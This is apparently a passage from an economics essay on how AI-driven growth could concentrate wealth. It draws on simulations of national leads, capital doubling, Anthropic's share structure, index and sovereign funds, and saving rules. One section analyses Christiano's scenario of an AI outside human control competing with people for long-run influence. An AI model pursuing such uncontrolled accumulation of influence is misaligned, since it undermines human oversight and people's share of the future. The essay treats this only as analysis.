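In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models the contest between copying and self-reinforcing growth more formally. In the model, a leader and a follower differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it on. Copying narrows these gaps, but better AI encourages wider use, which provides lessons that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months.

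Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the forces pulling the leader and follower together were stronger than those pushing them apart. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start had little effect on whether the two diverged, but it made a 100-fold gap more common.

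The "half" depends heavily on the ranges. In the simulations, a technological lead could by itself shrink at a rate of up to 30 percent a year or grow at up to 50 percent. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so in most runs a lead in AI grew by itself by assumption. Roughly three-quarters of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, typically in about ten years. Only about 5 percent of the others did, nearly all because the leader kept reinvesting its higher income in hardware. The evidence that AI leads grow by themselves therefore matters more than the number of simulations that ended in dominance.

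Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent the hundredfold gap once the leader was five times as rich. A strong package of measures, including tight controls on chips and on the leader's ability to build more hardware, prevented it in 93 percent of runs where the technological lead was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12 percent of runs where it was.

### One company against the world

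A company has a much smaller base than a country, but Davidson thinks it could coordinate better and keep more secrets. In his example, one company gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps because it is the first to automate AI research and then buys up most of the world's computing power. The company then has nearly all of the world's thinking capacity but still needs factories, machines and power stations. He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output, so the company can't simply buy a majority of it.

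To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or company would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of them and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $1 trillion × 2⁹, or $512 trillion, which is more than the $400 trillion everyone else has. The table shows the results for slower doubling, with the rest of the world still at $400 trillion.

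| Time for the company's capital to double | Capital after nine months | Share of all capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $512 trillion | 56% | 9 months |
| Two months | $23 trillion | 5% | 17 months |
| Three months | $8 trillion | 2% | 26 months |
| One year | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% | Nearly 9 years |

A larger starting sum would not help much. With $10 trillion, the company would still have to double its capital about every seven weeks to pass the rest of the world in nine months. If the company doubled its capital only once a year, the rest of the world would also have time to grow. Starting from the smaller sum, the company would need about nine years to catch up if the rest of the world's capital stayed constant, and about 14 years if that capital grew by 30 percent a year. If the rest of the world also doubled its capital every year,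 the company would never catch up.

Davidson originally bet against monthly doubling because he expects physical capital to double about once a year when AI first matches human abilities. He now thinks the nine months should begin after a *software intelligence explosion*, when AI systems rapidly improve their own software. The company's AI would be far more capable by then, so he considers very fast doubling more plausible than he did before. He still thinks success is unlikely overall. The company would have to hold off its government, which would have strong reasons to step in before a private firm controlled most of the country's industry.

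Capital that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold under Binder's fastest estimate. The company example therefore depends on machines far better than those in Binder's calculation. The revised starting date makes such machines easier to imagine, but it doesn't show how anyone would build them.

### How short a lead could be

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead of months could be enough. He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, new ships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead then would be equivalent to a lead of three years to about four months.

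Kokotajlo doubts that leaks and spying would speed up as much as growth, since the people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also describes how a project can get ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use what others publish as well as its own secrets. The project with the most secrets is therefore ahead of all the others, and if it also invents slightly faster than any one of them, its lead grows. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks a single company can keep secrets far better than a whole economy.

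His argument is about military power, and it implies much less about shares of output. An economy growing by 3 percent a year becomes 2.4 times as large in 30 years. If everything happened 100 times as fast, that growth would take about four months, so a leader with a four-month lead would be only 2.4 times as large as an otherwise equal rival and would have 71 percent of their combined output. It would need a lead of about 19 months to reach 99 percent.

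It is also doubtful that a lead would stay the same length as progress sped up. If each project's speed depends on its own progress, a follower stays the same number of months behind. But if new tools make everybody ten times as fast at once, the follower can catch up ten times as fast, and a one-year lead shrinks to about five weeks. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo accepted that a key step in his original argument was flawed. He also noted that a project that sells nothing in order to stay secret earns less and may lose to competitors that sell.

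### Claiming the solar system

A lead that comes from better technology would eventually disappear if technology has limits, because the leader would reach those limits and stop growing while the others caught up. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) describes a similar outcome for poor countries in a scenario called "the fade", where growth in rich countries slows again and poor countries close the gap by completing the same boom a few years later.

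Unclaimed resources could keep other countries from catching up. Suppose a country produces 90 percent of world output when large-scale collection of solar energy in space becomes possible, and it claims 90 percent of the best places to do so. When the others later match its technology, they will still have only 10 percent of the energy. Davidson therefore thinks that claiming space could make a temporary lead permanent, even if every country claimed only in proportion to its output.

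Whether a country with 60 percent of output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system is less clear. Other countries would see the stakes and have strong reasons to claim a share. But a podcast episode from Forethought lists several advantages of going first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from mistakes, and the use of material already in space instead of material launched from Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that several large technology companies have already announced plans for AI data centres in orbit, mainly because solar panels there get stronger and steadier sunlight.

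If governments divided the solar system among owners once, the date of the division could matter as much as the rule for owners who consume. A consumer that started with nine-tenths of all wealth and saved half of its income, while the other owners reinvested everything, would hold 47 percent of wealth when fully reinvested wealth had grown a hundredfold, but only 10 percent when it had grown 6,561-fold. A division in proportion to wealth would therefore give this consumer almost five times as large a part at the earlier point as at the later one.

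### Being shut out compared with spending too much

Davidson and Sytsma both describe the risk that an owner loses ground because it can't invest where the growth is. Davidson's countries differ in size and access to technology, and Sytsma's two blocs save the same fraction of income, so neither analysis measures how fast an owner who consumes would lose ground to one who reinvests and has the same opportunities.

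That can happen much faster. The table compares three owners with a reinvestor inside the fast-growing bloc. The excluded owner spends nothing and earns 3 percent a year. Returns compound continuously, so the owner who saves half loses ground slightly faster than with yearly compounding.

| Owner | Time to fall from 90% to 10% if the reinvestor's wealth doubles yearly | If it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
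| Inside, spends 4% of its wealth each year | 108 years | 108 years |
| Inside, saves half of its income | 13 years | 13 months |
| Outside, reinvests everything | 7 years | 6 months |

A bloc that followed Davidson's rule would not start by excluding the owners of nine-tenths of the world's wealth. But the same change in the ratio would reduce an excluded group's share from 40 percent of all wealth to less than 1 percent. Excluded owners already save everything, so they cannot slow their loss by saving more, as owners inside the bloc can.

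A ban on selling chips to a country holds back its factories, but its residents' wealth could still keep pace if they could buy shares in the companies pulling ahead. To exclude them as owners, the bloc would have to stop foreigners from investing in it or seize what they already held, or its fastest-growing companies would have to refuse outside money.

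## Keeping pace by owning shares in companies that reinvest

Holding shares in a fast-growing company seems an easy way for owners who consume to keep pace. The company puts its profits into more machines and its shares rise in value, so the owners' wealth grows even if they never decide to save. They can spend the dividends, or sell a few shares when they need money.

Suppose one company owns all the capital in an economy, worth 1,000, and earns a return of 30 percent a year. A consumer owns 10 of its 100 shares and a reinvestor owns the other 90. If the company reinvests all its profit, its capital grows to 1,300 in a year. The consumer's shares rise in value from 100 to 130, and the consumer still owns 10 percent of the economy's capital.

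So far the consumer has spent nothing. Now suppose the company pays out a fifth of its profit, or 60. The consumer receives 6 and spends it. The reinvestor receives 54 and buys 4.35 new shares from the company at 12.40 each. The company's capital is now 1,294, and the consumer's 10 shares are a 9.6 percent stake. The consumer's wealth has grown by 24 percent, to 124, and the reinvestor's by 30 percent. If the company paid no dividend, the consumer could raise the same 6 by selling about half a share to someone with cash, and its remaining shares would still be worth 124.

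A shareholder therefore loses ground only by withdrawing money, and the share formula applies as before. A consumer who started with 90 percent of the wealth and spent a fifth of a 30 percent return would take 93 years to fall to 10 percent. At a return of 100 percent, the fall would take 42 years. If the company paid out 1 percent of its value each year instead of a fifth of its profit, it would take 437 years at any return.

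The plan's main advantage is that it makes reinvesting the default, as it was for the Norwegian families who kept their shares. Whether that is enough for shareholders to keep pace depends on what else reduces their wealth.

### Losing a fraction of the company without losing money

Companies that want to grow faster than their profits allow can sell new shares. This causes *dilution*, a fall in an existing shareholder's fraction of the company. If the company sells the new shares at a fair price, dilution costs the shareholder nothing, unlike the loss of share that consumers suffer.

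A company that earns 40 percent a year can double its capital every year by raising money from new investors. If it starts with 100, it has 140 after a year and raises the other 60. The original owners now hold 70 percent of the company. After five years they hold only 17 percent, but the company is 32 times as large, so their stake has grown from 100 to 538, the same as if they had earned 40 percent a year anywhere else. If other owners also earn 40 percent, the original owners' share of all wealth doesn't change.

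Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, provides a real example. When it listed its shares in November 2026, it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). This implies about 18 billion shares in total, of which the new ones made up about 5.3 percent. Someone who had owned 1 percent of Anthropic now owned 0.95 percent, but the company had an extra $79 billion in cash. At the offer price, the stake was worth $14.2 billion both before and after the sale.

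Existing owners lose money when a company sells new shares too cheaply. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day. If $97 was the right price, the company sold each new share for $14 too little. In that case, each old share lost only about 80 cents, or 0.8 percent, because there were many more old shares than new ones.

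More dilution is likely across the industry. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. If Anthropic raised the full $800 billion by selling shares at its listing value, existing shareholders' fraction of the company would fall by about 35 percent. Their wealth would fall only if the company sold the shares too cheaply or wasted the money.

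### What fees, pay and taxes take

Fund managers and company insiders also take a cut, and how they calculate it matters more than its current size. As with spending, a charge on assets makes an owner lose ground at the same speed whatever the return, while a charge on gains does so faster as returns rise. The table shows how long an owner who pays the charge but spends nothing would take to fall from 90 to 10 percent of combined wealth, against a reinvestor who avoids the charge.

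| Yearly charge | Years at a 10% return | At 30% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of assets | 4,392 | 4,392 | 4,392 |
| 1% of assets | 437 | 437 | 437 |
| Free shares for insiders, equal to 2% of existing shares | 222 | 222 | 222 |
| 20% of gains | 239 | 93 | 42 |
| 2% of assets and 20% of gains | 114 | 65 | 35 |

A cheap index fund, which buys every company on a published list, charges roughly the fee in the first row. Funds that invest in private companies have often charged roughly the fee in the last row. At a return of 100 percent, an owner who pays the last row's fee and spends nothing loses ground about as fast as an owner who pays no fees and spends 12 percent of their wealth every year. Competition between AI managers could push fees down, since an obedient AI doesn't need a bonus. But a manager with access to a company that outsiders can't buy could still charge for that access.

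When a company gives insiders free shares, other shareholders own a smaller fraction of it, and their stake loses value unless the insiders' work is worth what they receive. This loss would shrink if AI replaced human founders and staff, although people who control a company could still pay themselves.

Taxes favour shares in companies that retain their profits. If a company pays out its whole 30 percent return and the state taxes dividends at 20 percent, a shareholder who reinvests everything left after tax can increase their wealth by only 24 percent a year. If the company instead retains everything, a shareholder could sell shares worth 6 percentage points of the return to cover spending and tax, and their wealth would grow just as fast as the reinvestor's.

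### Shares without votes

Shareholders who want more cash can normally elect directors who will pay it out, but Anthropic's public shareholders cannot. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. A trust elects a majority of the board through another special class of stock. Neither class carries any right to profits. The public buys Class A shares, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

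This separates wealth from control. The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly 9 percent of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If they do, they would own about 2 percent of the company but keep their majority of the general votes, which new share issues can't dilute.

For an owner trying to keep its share of wealth, weak voting rights may help. If most shareholders were consumers with full voting rights, they might vote for large dividends, and the company would grow more slowly. Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote for large dividends. Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary on the filing "There Will Be No Dividends". A shareholder who needs money can still sell shares, so the lack of a dividend does no harm as long as buyers pay a fair price.

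People who control a company may waste its money, because if they own only 2 percent of it, they lose only 2 cents of each dollar wasted. If investors worry about this, the shares will trade for less than the capital behind them. If the discount is a fifth, an owner who wants to spend 4 percent of its capital each year must sell 5 percent of it, and its share of all capital would fall from 90 to 10 percent in 86 years instead of 108. An owner who sells nothing loses nothing to the discount, provided the company keeps compounding at the full rate.

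Anthropic isn't obliged to do that either. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. That could make it an imperfect investment for an owner who wants maximum growth, but a slightly lower return would hardly matter. If the return were 29 percent instead of 30, the shareholder would take almost 570 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent of the combined wealth of the shareholder and a reinvestor who earned the full 30.

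So far, giving up votes hasn't cost investors much. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, American technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Weak votes probably aren't the reason for the higher returns, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand control. But the data suggest that owners who refuse to buy such shares could miss a lot of growth. In 2025, 41 percent of newly listed American companies had several share classes, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Established companies have similar arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's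 *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

### Growth before a company lists

A saver with an index fund owns a share of every company in the index, but a company can do much of its growing before it joins. In June 2026 Anthropic was still private and was valued at $965 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). By November, the offer price implied a value 47 percent higher, excluding the cash raised in the listing. Any private money it raised in between would account for part of the rise. Ordinary savers shared in this growth mainly through Amazon and Google, which both owned stakes.

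Suppose that private companies earn 60 percent a year and listed ones 30, and that enough companies list each year to keep private ones at their present 19 percent of American corporate capital. All capital together then earns 35.7 percent. An index investor who owns only listed companies and reinvests everything would fall from 90 to 10 percent of their combined wealth in about 102 years against someone who owned a slice of the whole economy, and in 21 years against someone who owned only private companies. In the first case, the index investor loses ground about as fast as someone who owns a slice of the whole economy but spends 4 percent of their wealth a year. The 60 percent is invented, and the 19 percent includes many ordinary businesses as well as AI startups, so the true loss from missing private companies may be far smaller.

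Listing doesn't immediately solve the problem, because each index has its own entry rules. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered relaxing its rules for very large new companies, but decided in June to keep them unchanged for the S&P 500, the most widely followed American index. A company must still have made a profit both over the past year and in the latest quarter, so Fortune (2026) expected SpaceX to wait a long time to join. The Nasdaq-100 adds new companies sooner. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will join it on 21 December, about a month after listing, and that JPMorgan expects funds tracking the index to buy more than $12 billion of shares.

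Parekh dislikes the fast route because index funds have to buy at any price. A slower rule protects savers from paying too much for a new company, but they miss more of the growth if the company does well. Waiting a year for a company to qualify matters little at a 10 percent return, but when capital doubles every year, savers who wait will pay twice as much for the same shares.

Savers could also buy shares in Anthropic's listing. The company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. That is up to 196 million shares, worth $16 billion, but only about 1 percent of the company.

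The plan is no use to people who have nothing to invest. In figures for 2023 that Trammell gives, American households' holdings of listed shares divide like this:

| Households by wealth | Share of listed stock owned |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock at all. If everyone held on to their shares and reinvested every dividend, each group would keep the same percentage of all stock, and the bottom half would still own 1 percent.

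People in the bottom half of the wealth distribution hold about half their wealth in housing, mostly their own homes. Trammell thinks a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy, since it makes nothing that robots or computers need. If a family has half its wealth in a house that never rises in value and half in shares that grow by 30 percent a year, after nine years it will have 55 percent of what it would have had with everything in shares, and that percentage will keep falling towards 50.

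### Whether anyone can own a slice of everything

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks indexing has a more basic problem than entry rules. He expects AI to create new kinds of capital, as the Industrial Revolution did, and an index of today's companies would miss them. Europe's landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the state, and industry badly needed capital. Yet over the next 100 to 200 years they went from dominating society to being minor players. In theory, they could have sold or mortgaged their land to buy factories, canals and railways, but most of the growth went to new firms in new industries. Many of those firms started with a small loan and paid for their own expansion, so outsiders had little chance to buy in.

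He also argues that even if the owners of existing capital lose only 1 percent of value to newcomers in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically toward zero, and the rounds come sooner when growth is faster. In practice, he thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of the value.

The size of the leak matters a great deal, however. Suppose existing owners hold 90 percent of all capital and the leak is 50 percent, so they receive only half of their proportional share of new capital. When capital doubles from 100 to 200, they gain 45 instead of 90 and own 135, or 67.5 percent. Each further doubling cuts their share by another quarter, and after eight doublings they have 9 percent. That takes 58 years if capital grows by 10 percent a year, and eight years if it doubles annually. With a leak of 1 percent, each doubling cuts their share by only half a percent. Even after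 the 44 doublings needed to use the Sun's whole output, they would still own 72 percent.

We can't tell from the landowners' decline which of these leaks is closer to the truth, because many landed families also lived lavishly on their rents. Some of their loss may be what any owner who consumes would have lost.

Davidson replied that people wouldn't have to rely on index funds. Their AIs could look for promising new companies and invest in them, much as venture capitalists do for their clients now. He thought this would fail only if the AIs were badly misaligned. If AIs are obedient, his reply seems to answer the part of Millidge's argument that rests on information, because an AI that can recognise a new kind of capital can tell its owner to buy it.

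David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered that good advice is no help if the law forbids the purchase. Most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. He suspected this was a mostly unintended effect of consumer protection laws and of regulations that discourage companies from going public.

His example is weaker now, because OpenAI is the only one of his three companies still private. xAI reached the stock market in June 2026 as part of SpaceX, and Anthropic followed in November. But both listed late, and Anthropic was worth more than a trillion dollars before most people could buy a share directly. The next important company might stay private for just as long.

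Another participant pointed out that these laws restrict AIs at least as much as people, so they give AIs no advantage over human investors. Davidson agreed, and concluded that the laws would concentrate wealth among the people with legal access. When AIs own nothing, the gap that matters is between people with access and people without it. Those without access lose ground even if both groups save everything.

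Explosive growth would by itself weaken some of the legal barriers. American law has long reserved most private share offerings for people who earn more than $200,000 a year or own more than $1 million besides their home. Someone with $100,000 in listed shares growing by 30 percent a year would pass $1 million in just under nine years. By then, however, an investor who started with the same amount and earned 60 percent a year in private companies would have about six times as much.

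### Funds that own shares for everybody

A public fund can hold shares on behalf of people who own none, and it is large enough to get good terms. Norway has invested its oil revenue this way since 1996. Its fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, roughly twenty times Norway's share of the world's population, and more than half of its value has come from investment returns rather than oil. But Norwegian governments have repeatedly refused to let it invest in private equity, so, like a small saver's index fund, it leaves out private companies.

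How long such a fund could keep its share depends on its withdrawal rule. Norway's guideline allows the government to spend the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government put at 4 percent in 2001 and has put at 3 percent since 2017. If a fund always spent 3 percent, its share would take 144 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent against an owner who reinvested everything. Norway's guideline has protected its fund well at ordinary returns, but it lets spending rise with the expected return. If that return rose to 30 percent and the government spent all of it, the fund would stop growing, and the same fall would take 17 years. At 100 percent, it would take just over six.

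Alaska's oil fund, by contrast, has a rule that would restrain spending during an explosion. The state may withdraw 5 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years, leaving out the most recent, and uses part of the money to pay residents a yearly dividend. When the fund grows slowly, that average is close to its current value. If the fund earned 30 percent a year, the average would lag so much that the withdrawal would be only about 2.6 percent of current value, and at 100 percent it would be about 1 percent. The fall from 90 to 10 percent would take 167 years in the first case and about 440 in the second. Alaska chose the average to smooth its budget, and the legislature could change the rule. Residents might well ask it to if the fund were doubling every year.

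Oil paid for both funds, but resource income is too small to buy much of an AI economy, so a fund meant to do that would need another way to acquire capital. In 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed that large companies give 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in new shares, to a fund for all American adults, alongside a tax on land. The policy would deliberately dilute existing shareholders. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own half of these companies after about 27 years, however fast they grew.

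Such a fund could also pay out money for ever without its share falling to zero. If it spends a fraction p of its assets each year while everyone else reinvests, the incoming shares eventually balance the spending when

fund's assets / other owners' assets = 0.025 / (p − 0.025)

With a payout of 5 percent, the fund eventually owns half of all capital, and with a payout of 10 percent, it owns a quarter. These levels don't depend on the rate of return. But the fund would take decades to get close to them, and if capital were doubling every year, most of the growth might be over by then. A fund that received a tenth of each year's profits in shares would adjust faster at such high returns. If it paid nothing out, it would own half of all capital in 76 years at a return of 10 percent, but in less than 14 years at 100 percent.

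Altman's plan would give citizens money and shares from the fund, but those who sold their shares to reinvestors would undo the transfer. Trammell suggests that governments might have to cap the rate of spending to keep people from running down assets that they and their heirs will always need. He points out that Americans already can't withdraw their Social Security while they are young. A 2025 American law applies the same idea to shares. It provides $1,000 in an index fund for every child born from 2025 through 2028, and the money is locked up until the year the child turns 18.

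A child would have about $112,000 at 18 if the fund returned 30 percent a year, and about $262 million if it returned 100 percent. Either way, the child would only have kept pace with other owners who earned the same return. The children born in the United States in a year get about $3.6 billion in total, or 0.25 percent of what Anthropic was worth at its listing.

Other proposals would change which companies the public can invest in. Trammell mentions a 2025 plan by Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into one or a few very large companies, publicly traded and regulated like utilities. Savers would no longer miss the growth that happens while companies are private. But if listed shares stayed divided as they are now, the wealthiest tenth of Americans would receive 93 percent of the gains.

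Full public ownership would remove the problem, not just slow it down. Trammell describes an economy in which the state owns all the capital, AI entrepreneurs compete to use it well, and people receive equal payments. He doesn't think this would require central planning. Nobody could buy anyone else's claim on the capital, so someone who spent every payment would keep the same claim as someone who spent nothing.

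## Whether the loss happens once or goes on for ever

Where people are free to sell their capital, an owner who spends gives up some of its share. In 2019 Paul Christiano argued that this loss happens only once, and that the owner can then keep its remaining share.

Christiano was writing about an AI outside human control that competes with people for influence over the distant future. Suppose it has 1 percent of the world's resources. People could divide the other 99 percent among 99 groups, each as large as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does to gain influence, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people should keep 99 percent of the influence. Christiano called this premise the strategy-stealing assumption, after a term from game theory, and listed eleven ways it could fail. The last was that people also care about things other than the distant future.

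If the AI devotes everything to the long run and people devote only a tenth, then

AI's influence = 1 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 9.2 percent

Christiano rounded this to 10 percent. He thought the AI would gain this advantage once, and the contest would then continue on equal terms between the AI and the resources people had set aside for the future. A majority might win back the loss by taxing savers. The calculation would be the same if the 1 percent belonged to a human owner who reinvested everything through an obedient AI.

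### A tenth of wealth or a tenth of income

The result depends on what people set aside a tenth of. Suppose it is their wealth, and they reinvest everything that tenth earns and live on the income from the rest. If the AI starts with 1 unit of wealth out of 100, people's reinvested 9.9 units grow as fast as the AI's, while their other 89.1 units stay constant. Once the reinvested wealth has grown a hundredfold, the AI has 8.5 percent of all wealth, and its share never exceeds 9.2 percent. This is the fixed-sum rule again, and people with limited wants might follow it without trying.

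Now suppose people reinvest a tenth of their income every year. Their wealth always grows more slowly than the AI's, so the loss continues:

| AI's share of all wealth | Years at a 10% return | Years at a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 9% | 27 | 4 |
| 50% | 54 | 8 |
| 91% | 81 | 12 |

The second row shows Christiano's one-time loss. His argument is right for people who set aside a fund and leave it alone, but it doesn't cover people who keep saving a smaller fraction of their income than their rivals.

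Taxing savers would also work differently in the two cases. After a one-time loss, a single levy of 89 percent on the AI's wealth, paid into people's long-run fund, would permanently restore the original 99 to 1 division. If people instead kept losing ground because they saved only a tenth of their income, they would have to repeat that levy every 27 years at a return of 10 percent, and about every four years at 100 percent.

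### How large a single loss can be

Wei Dai, who writes on AI and decision theory, objected that even a one-time loss could be very large. People may be wrong to give the distant future so little weight. If they would regret this after thinking it over, a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what the future might have been worth.

The formula supports him. If people devote a hundredth of their resources to the long run instead of a tenth, the AI ends up with half of all influence. If they devote a thousandth, it ends up with 91 percent.

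Christiano answered that he was worried about this too, but he expected a well-designed AI to gather the kinds of resources its user would find valuable, including the power to decide later what to do with them. As long as the user and the AI both understood that rivals were accumulating something useful, the AI could accumulate it as well. Dai replied that understanding the problem may not be enough. Someone playing chess against a superhuman program can see that they are losing ground and still not know how to respond, except by letting another program choose every move.

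Saving is easier than chess, since the remedy for losing ground is to spend less. An obedient AI could explain that to its owner in a minute, but it would still follow an order to buy a yacht.

Dai also pointed out that people whose values are inconsistent over time might lose more than once. Someone might decide today to spend nine-tenths of a fortune and keep a tenth for the distant future, then split what is left the same way a few years later. Each new decision moves them down another row of the table.

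### A group with a few reinvestors

A group can stop losing ground even if most of its members never change their habits. Take consumers with 90 percent of all wealth and rivals with 10 percent who reinvest everything. If all the consumers save half of their income, the group's share falls towards zero. But suppose a twentieth of the group's wealth, or 4.5 percent of the total, belongs to members who reinvest everything. At a return of 10 percent, the two groups compare like this:

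| Year | Group's share if all save half | Mixed group's share | Part held by its reinvestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 4.5% |
| 25 | 74% | 76% | 11% |
| 50 | 47% | 56% | 20% |
| 75 | 22% | 42% | 26% |
| 100 | 8% | 35% | 29% |
| 150 | 0.8% | 31% | 31% |

The mixed group's share settles at 4.5 / (4.5 + 10), or 31 percent. At a return of 10 percent, its wealth grows by only 5.25 percent in the first year, because nearly all of it belongs to people who spend half their income. As the reinvestors come to own more of the group's wealth, its growth rate rises towards that of its rivals. The reinvestors own half of the group's wealth after 63 years at a return of 10 percent, 24 years at 30 percent and 10 years at 100 percent.

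The same mathematics applies when economists don't know which discount rate to use. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) shows that the further away a payment is, the more its present value depends on the lowest possible rate. If the right rate is equally likely to be 2 or 6 percent, a dollar due in 200 years is worth about 0.9 cents today on average, and almost all of that comes from the 2 percent case.

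The group's final share of total wealth depends heavily on how much of the group's wealth reinvestors own at the start. If they own a hundredth of it, the group ends up with 8 percent of the total. For the group to keep a majority, reinvestors need to own at least a ninth.

For the loss to stop, the group's thriftiest members also have to save as large a share of their income as their rivals do. If they save nine-tenths of it instead of all of it, the loss slows but never stops. At a return of 10 percent, the group has 21 percent of all wealth after one century and 3 percent after three.

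So Christiano's claim can hold for the group while failing for most of its members. In the example, the share of all wealth held by members who save half falls from 85.5 percent to almost zero, though they become far richer in absolute terms. The 31 percent that the group keeps belongs to its other members.

Whether that 31 percent preserves anything the rest cared about depends on what the group had in common. If its members all wanted to keep a language alive, a few rich speakers might do that for everyone. If they each wanted a say in how the economy uses its resources, the members who held 95 percent of the original wealth no longer have one.

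Christiano has argued elsewhere that this kind of selection favours patience and not selfishness as such, since anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to accumulate. That seems right, but patience may go along with particular aims. A charity that buys mosquito nets this year loses share to one that invests the money to help people in a thousand years. Altruists as a group may therefore keep their share while those who want to fight malaria now lose theirs.

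### What could restart the loss

The mixed group's share stays at 31 percent only while its reinvestors keep reinvesting. Suppose every thirty years, a tenth of their wealth passes to heirs who save only half their income. At a return of 10 percent, the group's share would fall to about 15 percent over ten generations. If the rivals' heirs were just as likely to become spenders, reinvestors on both sides would lose the same fraction of their wealth to spenders, and the group's share would not fall.

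Inheritance matters less when growth is very fast, because a fortune fully reinvested at a return of 100 percent a year grows about a billionfold in thirty years.

Owners who consume can also switch to reinvesting, and they keep a much larger share if they do so early. If the whole group that saves half began reinvesting everything after 25 years, at a return of 10 percent, its share would stop falling at 74 percent. If the group waited until year 50, its share would stop falling at 47 percent. At a return of 100 percent, its share would be 68 percent if it switched after five years but only 34 percent if it switched after ten. Temporary spending therefore causes a one-time loss, but owners who expect to switch later can lose most of their share in the meantime.

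Most people accumulate wealth to use it eventually, and the rivals may do the same. If the rivals in the mixed example began spending 4 percent of their wealth every year while the group's remaining reinvestors spent nothing, the group would climb from 31 percent to half of all wealth in about 20 years. If the group's reinvestors started spending first, its share would start falling again. Anyone who cares about relative wealth therefore has a reason to wait for the other side to start spending first.

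### Who would inherit the earth

Trammell expects the world to end up belonging to people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves to keep saving and investing that way. He considers the right amount of risk to be close to that given by the Kelly rule, which maximises the average logarithm of wealth and so the typical rate of compound growth.

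The earlier investment, which was equally likely to gain 40 percent or lose 20 percent in a year, illustrates the Kelly rule if cash earns nothing and borrowing is free. An investor that keeps half its wealth in cash typically grows by 3.9 percent a year. Investing everything raises that to 5.8 percent. Under the Kelly rule, the investor also borrows a quarter of its wealth and invests that too, which raises typical growth to 6.1 percent. Borrowing more lowers typical growth, to 3.9 percent with twice its wealth invested and to zero with two and a half times.

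Caution alone can therefore make an investor lose ground for ever. The investor who keeps half in cash would typically fall from 90 to 10 percent of combined wealth in about 215 years against one who follows the Kelly rule, even if neither spends anything. According to Trammell, if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the long run. He suggests that people who start out poor and want a large share take unusually large risks, but warns that they will probably go bust.

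If governments instead permanently limit how much richer the richest can be than a typical person, Trammell thinks the people who have the most children might eventually own most of the wealth. For example, if every person owned the same amount of capital, and one group grew by 2 percent a year while the other stayed the same size, the stable group's share of all wealth would fall from 90 to 10 percent in about 220 years.

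### Committing heirs to save

A reinvestor who worries about heirs can try to limit how fast they spend. Trammell points out that family trusts already let people leave wealth to descendants without giving them the right to spend it quickly. He expects such arrangements to become more popular once heirs can't earn back what they spend, and the families and foundations that use them to receive a growing share of income.

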